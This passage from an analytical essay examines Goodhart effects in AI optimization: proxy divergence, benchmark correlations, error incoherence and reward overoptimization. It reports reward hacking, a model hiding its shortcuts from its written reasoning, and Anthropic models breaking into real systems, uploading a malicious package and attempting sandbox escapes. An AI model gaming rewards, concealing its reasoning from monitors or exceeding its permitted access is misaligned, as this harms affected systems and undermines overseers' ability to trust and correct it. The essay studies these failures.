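El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm that changes its user's tastes. The proxy underestimated how strongly past recommendations would influence the user. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the true value had a correlation of 0.8. The best version had a true value of 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score had one of only 986. They present this very simple model as suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real systems.

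### Is a strong effect the default?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses these results to argue for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI systems. Nobody can write down everything people want from such a system, so the proxy always leaves something out. Maier and colleagues think the discrepancy is unlikely to have a lighter tail than true value, and conclude that a strong Goodhart effect is a plausible default. Since nobody can tell in advance where the effect begins, they want developers to stop optimizing early or restrict what the system can learn.

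The theorems don't support this conclusion as it stands. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular distributions, but they wrongly treat a lighter-tailed discrepancy as necessary for avoiding a strong effect. Normal errors are benign when true value is also normal, and exponential errors with bounded true value only stop improvement. Even power-law errors, if they are independent of true value, only return it to its average. The proofs that true value falls to its minimum assume that bad options have the largest errors. This assumption is quite plausible for an AI system that can tamper with its own tests, but it doesn't follow from having an imperfect proxy.

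Not knowing the shape of a tail is also no evidence that it is heavy. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of some reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. Gui and colleagues tested reward models on computer-checkable answers and found few failures at the extremes, all in coding tasks. These tests cover limited searches and tasks with checkable answers, so they are much weaker evidence about goals that are hard to measure.

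The argument that nobody can locate the turning point is stronger, and the example of rare errors illustrates it well. But it is also a problem for the proposed limit, because if nobody knows where the harm begins, a limit could easily come too late, or so early that most of the benefit is lost.

### Timetables that differ mainly in waste

Suppose the clinic's scheduling software generates timetables with an average of 60 usable hours and a standard deviation of 10. On average, the timetables split those hours equally between patients and follow-up, and the share for patients has a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points. The shared-budget formula then gives a correlation of 0.89 between patient hours and follow-up hours. If the timetables differed less in waste, so that the standard deviation of usable hours was 5 instead of 10, the correlation would be 0.62.

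Suppose one timetable in 1,000 gives 60 hours to patients and none to follow-up. It wastes as much time as the average timetable but has more patient hours than almost any ordinary one. Including these timetables lowers the correlation only from 0.89 to 0.83, a much smaller change than halving the spread of waste causes.

If true value is patient hours plus twice the follow-up hours, an average timetable is worth 90. The timetable with the most patient hours is worth about 112 on average when the software chooses from 10, and about 120 when it chooses from 100. The average drops to about 88 when it chooses from 1,000 and to 60 when it chooses from 10,000. Unlike in the example of random scoring errors, true value does not recover, because every timetable with more patient hours than the ordinary ones has no follow-up.

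A manager who checks a random sample of 100 timetables has a 90 per cent chance of missing all the ones with no follow-up. She would need a sample of about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But if she ranks 10,000 timetables by patient hours and checks only the top ten, nearly all of those ten will have no follow-up.

Gui and colleagues recommend this kind of check for reward models. They compare the true value of the highest-scoring answers with the average for all answers, and limit the number of answers to choose from if the highest-scoring ones are worse. In one test, a reward model scored answers to mathematics problems without seeing the questions. Accuracy was highest when choosing from four answers and about six percentage points lower when choosing from 256. The top 1 per cent of answers by score were also less accurate than the average answer, so the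 check would have revealed the problem.

The check has to include at least as many options as the search that follows. Gui and colleagues prove that if a proxy goes wrong only in the top fraction δ of scores, the effect on the best of N options is at most Nδ times the full range of true value. If the fault is limited to the top 1 in 10,000 scores and N is 64, the effect is less than 1 per cent of that range, so good results with 64 options are almost no evidence about searches through 10,000.

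Even a large sample can miss timetables that a more capable optimizer would construct deliberately. If ordinary software produced a timetable with 100 patient hours only once in ten billion attempts, no practical sample would contain it. The manager could still predict from the staff rota that such a timetable would leave no time for follow-up, because the clinic has only 100 hours.

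## Do better AI systems also do better on what is not measured?

We could predict from the clinic's staff rota what strong optimization would sacrifice, but nobody has an equivalent for an AI system. People argue instead from how past systems behaved, and they draw opposite conclusions from the same record of improvement.

One view is that competence brings good behaviour with it, because a system that understands people better also understands what they would object to. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, comes close to this. It presents the model as both the most intelligent in the world and the one most in line with human values, and links this to a better grasp of what users intend. It also mentions heavy investment in alignment (making AI systems do what people want), so OpenAI isn't claiming that competence alone was enough.

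The other conclusion is that early gains come from removing errors and will not last. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) worry that once more capable models stop making other mistakes, most of the remaining error will come from badly specified objectives. Maier and colleagues argue for limiting optimization because they expect something similar.

### A strong common factor

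A *benchmark* is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, ranked models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, so a model that does well on one kind of test usually does well on others. If a single general capability explained all the correlation between benchmarks and was equally related to each one, a correlation of 0.73 would mean that each benchmark correlates at about 0.85 with that capability.

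Some of this comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover a long period. Suppose general capability accounts for 73 per cent of the variance on each benchmark, and the other 27 per cent is specific to that benchmark. Among models released in the same season, the variance from general capability might be only a tenth as large, while the specific variance stays the same. The correlation would then be 0.073/(0.073 + 0.27), or about 0.21. Someone choosing between this month's leading models could infer little about their scores on one benchmark from their scores on another.

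Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found one general factor with another that found three, and attributes the difference to the choice of tests and models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a second that was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that score high on the second component, called "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, are good at tasks that require many steps of independent action but weaker at vision and perhaps at mathematics.

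That looks like a trade-off between skills, but, as with the decathletes, a second component would show this kind of pattern even without one.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies Spearman's analysis of pupils' test scores to the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. He stresses that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. If every model got full marks on every test, they would all be extremely capable, but their scores would have no common factor.

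### Correlations among measured goods

These comparisons include only measured goods, and developers often train their models with such tests in mind. We therefore can't infer from the common factor how closely an unmeasured good follows general capability. Its correlation with a typical benchmark would be 0.68 if its loading on the common factor were 0.8, but only about 0.09 if its loading were 0.1. The benchmark scores are equally compatible with both loadings.

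Safety benchmarks are meant to measure some of the goods that otherwise go unmeasured. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that around half of them closely tracked general capability and the amount of computing used in training. Scores for truthfulness and for resisting a fixed set of attacks rose strongly with capability. Scores for bias, resisting attacks that adapt, and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) were weakly correlated with capability. Measures of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and weaponization risk were negatively correlated with it.

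Ren and colleagues read the first group as a sign that many safety benchmarks measure capability by accident, not as evidence that competence brings safety. Such benchmarks let developers present ordinary progress as progress in safety. For example, a test of truthfulness is partly a test of knowing the facts, so it will correlate with other tests of knowledge for the same reason that Thomson's sets of dice correlated. That correlation is weak evidence about whether a model would lie to get a higher score. The negative group is easier to interpret. A model that knows more chemistry also knows more that would help someone make a chemical weapon, so a gain in capability can itself be the harm.

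Much recent progress looks like the removal of slack. OpenAI reports that on a test of using a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent in roughly 40 simulated minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent in roughly 75. Sol therefore fell short of what is now possible in both speed and accuracy. But Astra is a new model, and its feasible set may be larger than Sol's. If so, the gains need not come from removing waste, and the comparison is like one between clinics with different numbers of staff.

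### Equal on the index, unequal at work

Benchmarks differ from jobs in ways that could let a system improve on what is measured without improving on what is not. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for the test. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on work-like benchmarks to rise with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained to show that a system could do a whole job.

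Epoch AI therefore gave models some of its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65 per cent each. The two were also close on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Astra scored 166 and Fable 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

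*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November tests of their successors. These again roughly tied on the index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent on the work and GPT-6.2 Astra 65. So models that nearly tied on the index did equally well at work in one round and differed by 17 points in the next.

The gap may be partly chance. If the difference between two models typically varied by 25 points from one task to another, an average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, and the true gap could be from a couple of points to more than 30. The gap also depends on which kinds of work are counted. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, though they judged it bad at software engineering.

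Either way, this is a difference between two models, not a trade-off within one. GPT-6.2 Astra's average was the same as its predecessor's, so there is no sign that gaining benchmark points made it worse at real work. The index doesn't determine how well a model works. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also argues that equal steps on such an index need not be equal steps in ability.

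### Random errors and consistent ones

If growing competence mostly removes errors, it matters which errors remain. A model may fail differently every time it tries a task, or it may do the same wrong thing consistently. Hägele and colleagues separate the two by giving a model the same task many times. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Then

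error = bias² + variance.

*Error-incoherence* is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a clinic's booking software should allow 30 minutes for an appointment, but the health authority has wrongly set the software's target at 29. The table shows three versions of the software.

| Version | Average length in minutes (standard deviation) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
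|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 (3) | 16 | 9 | 25 | 36% |
| Second | 29 (2) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| Third | 29 (0.2) | 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 4% |

The second version is more "incoherent" than the first, even though its answers vary less, because its bias has shrunk faster. The third follows the authority's target almost perfectly, and nearly all of its remaining error comes from the authority's mistake.

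Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The tasks were multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, software repairs that automatic tests could check, and questions about AI risk, including how a model would respond to being disconnected. For most tasks, the researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question.

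Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors also became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer step by step, and found that bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. They infer that when advanced systems fail at hard tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

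They also report that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. Even among repeated attempts at the same question, the longer ones had more incoherent errors, though they were about equally accurate. However, a model may reason for longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers allowed the models more reasoning, incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4. As with the birds, the intervention reversed the natural comparison, and it is better evidence of what extra reasoning does.

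Inconsistent results don't imply inconsistent aims, either. A burglar who tries a different window every night has a stable goal, but if he usually fails, a record of the windows he broke would look random.

Random errors are also easier to remove than systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Averaging 32 answers would leave about 3 per cent of the variance. They point out that averaging is rarely possible for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo one attempt and try again. Where averaging is possible, better engineering will tend to remove the variance and leave the bias.

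The study can't show how much of that bias will come from bad objectives, because it used tasks where the right answer and the intended answer were the same. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a part caused by failing to follow the training objective and a part caused by the objective itself. They worry that the second part will dominate where objectives are poorly specified, as in the third version of the booking software.

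Error still fell from 25 to 5 to 1.04 across the three versions, so the software can keep getting better even when a wrong target accounts for almost all of the remaining error. The gains reverse only if optimization makes the wrong target more harmful, as it did when the clinic reached its frontier and began taking hours from follow-up.

### Scores that improved while behaviour did not

Gao, Schulman and Hilton looked for such a reversal in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. Then they optimized a language model's answers by the scores of the small models. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. When they kept the best of N answers, the gain in that score roughly followed

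gain = d(α − βd), where d² = log N − (N − 1)/N.

d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from ordinary ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the improvement wears off. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. With two answers to choose from, d is 0.44, and the β term takes away only 9 per cent of the gain. The peak comes at a d of 2.5, which requires about 1,400 answers. The peak depends on both α and β, but small searches therefore give a good estimate of α and hardly any information about β.

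This experiment used another reward model in place of people, so it shows how imitation fails but not how often developers' real scores fail. More recent experiments use tasks that models can cheat on. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* uses open models to repeat an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. The open models consistently learned to cheat, and they misbehaved badly on some of the other tests, but not consistently across all of them. Good behaviour that was not scored therefore did not always fall along with honest work.

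A penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour worked in the traffic simulation, but in another case it led a model to cheat while its written reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem. Perhaps normal-looking reasoning was the easiest way to stay close to the original model. Other kinds of misbehaviour were more common without the penalty, so it seems to have reduced those while hiding the cheating.

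Google found a similar mismatch between a model's reasoning and its conduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent during training, while words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

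If the model took 100 shortcuts in a given number of tasks at the start of the run, it would have taken 126 in the same number of tasks at the end. The number it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. Someone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would still have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. So the penalty probably caused the silence, but this comparison doesn't establish that it caused the extra shortcuts, which might have increased anyway. There is also no reason to think the model was near the limit of its abilities. A proxy can fail well inside the frontier if the easiest way to improve the score is to hide what the score was meant to detect.

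### Reckless pursuit of a task

The most detailed evidence about a single lapse comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. Each model was doing a security exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company's system to find a secret. Each was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

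During the incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and it clearly recognized evidence of real systems at only 1 per cent of its steps. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. The model had the skill to see where it was, but something about the situation kept it from using that skill, so this was not simply an honest mistake of the kind that a more capable model would avoid.

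Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with changes. When the model was about to commit to the upload, it admitted that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of replays, and in about 88 per cent when given clearer evidence of a real target. It went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays either way. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three more turns since. When told explicitly that the target was live on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

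These results fit with a model that has learned to finish tasks and interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. A lack of skill explains them poorly. An experiment on training also seems to support this explanation. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat for reward, then put it in a simulation based on an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The version trained to cheat attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight production models attacked.

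However, more training did not simply make the problem worse. Anthropic scored models from 1 to 10 on how far they distorted evidence to suit themselves. Early in reinforcement learning, when a model learns from rewards, Claude Opus 5 averaged 4.4. The newest models typically scored 1.9 by the end of the middle stage and 1.7 late in the process. Anthropic found no single root cause for what happened with Mythos 5.

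One decision in the training of Mythos 5 does look like a trade-off. Anthropic made two versions. The first had practised on impossible tasks where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. The second had not, and Anthropic had also penalized it for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second much more usable, and Anthropic released it even though it did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests. We would expect this gain in usability to come with a loss of restraint if the model were on a frontier.

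Anthropic now believes that the practice on impossible tasks did little to make the first version lazy, and that leaving it out was a mistake. If so, the model could have been more restrained without becoming much less usable, and Anthropic left the practice out more because of bad information than because of a real trade-off. In a later experiment, a version with more of this practice averaged 2.8 on the scale for bending evidence, an improvement on the released model's 4.1. Someone would also have to test whether that version is less useful than the released model.

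Anthropic's newer models behaved better. In simulations of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In a separate test, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its restricted environment in 59 per cent of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable model in the group, so these results seem to support the view that competence brings good behaviour.

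But Anthropic had also removed faulty training tasks and added alignment training in the meantime. Capability and training changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Harm didn't follow capability very closely across the eight models either. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, did severe harm in only 12 per cent of runs, while the older Opus 4.6 did so in 21 per cent. These percentages are uncertain because the automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour, and because the surroundings were simulated and a model could correctly conclude that they were.

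### Comparisons and interventions

The evidence for lasting improvement comes mostly from comparing models. Scores on different benchmarks rise together, many safety scores rise with them, and Anthropic's newest models are less reckless than Mythos 5. But these comparisons don't separate the effect of capability from the effects of everything else developers changed. The evidence for the optimistic view would be stronger if someone made a model more capable without changing its alignment training and found that its unscored behaviour improved too.

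The evidence for the pessimistic view comes mostly from changing what a model is rewarded for, or how hard someone optimizes the reward. It includes the reversal that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found, Google's silent shortcuts, and the version of Opus 4.8 that learned to cheat. These are better tests of cause and effect, but the researchers used small models or deliberately bad rewards, so the results show that gains can reverse, not that they will in leading models. Both views may also be right about different goods. Better understanding could prevent accidental harm, while stronger optimization could increase the harm a model does to finish its task.

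We can't tell from a system's high capability how close it is to the point where gains reverse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of cybersecurity skills. These scores are at or near the maximum, but a system can reach a test's maximum without reaching the edge of the feasible set. Suppose the health authority stopped counting after 40 hours with patients. A clinic at (40, 10) and a clinic at (40, 60) would both get full marks, although the first wastes half its time and the second wastes none. Neither could raise its score by taking hours from follow-up. If a score has no ceiling, as with revenue or the number of tasks completed, a clinic or a developer has a reason to keep raising it after the spare hours have run out.
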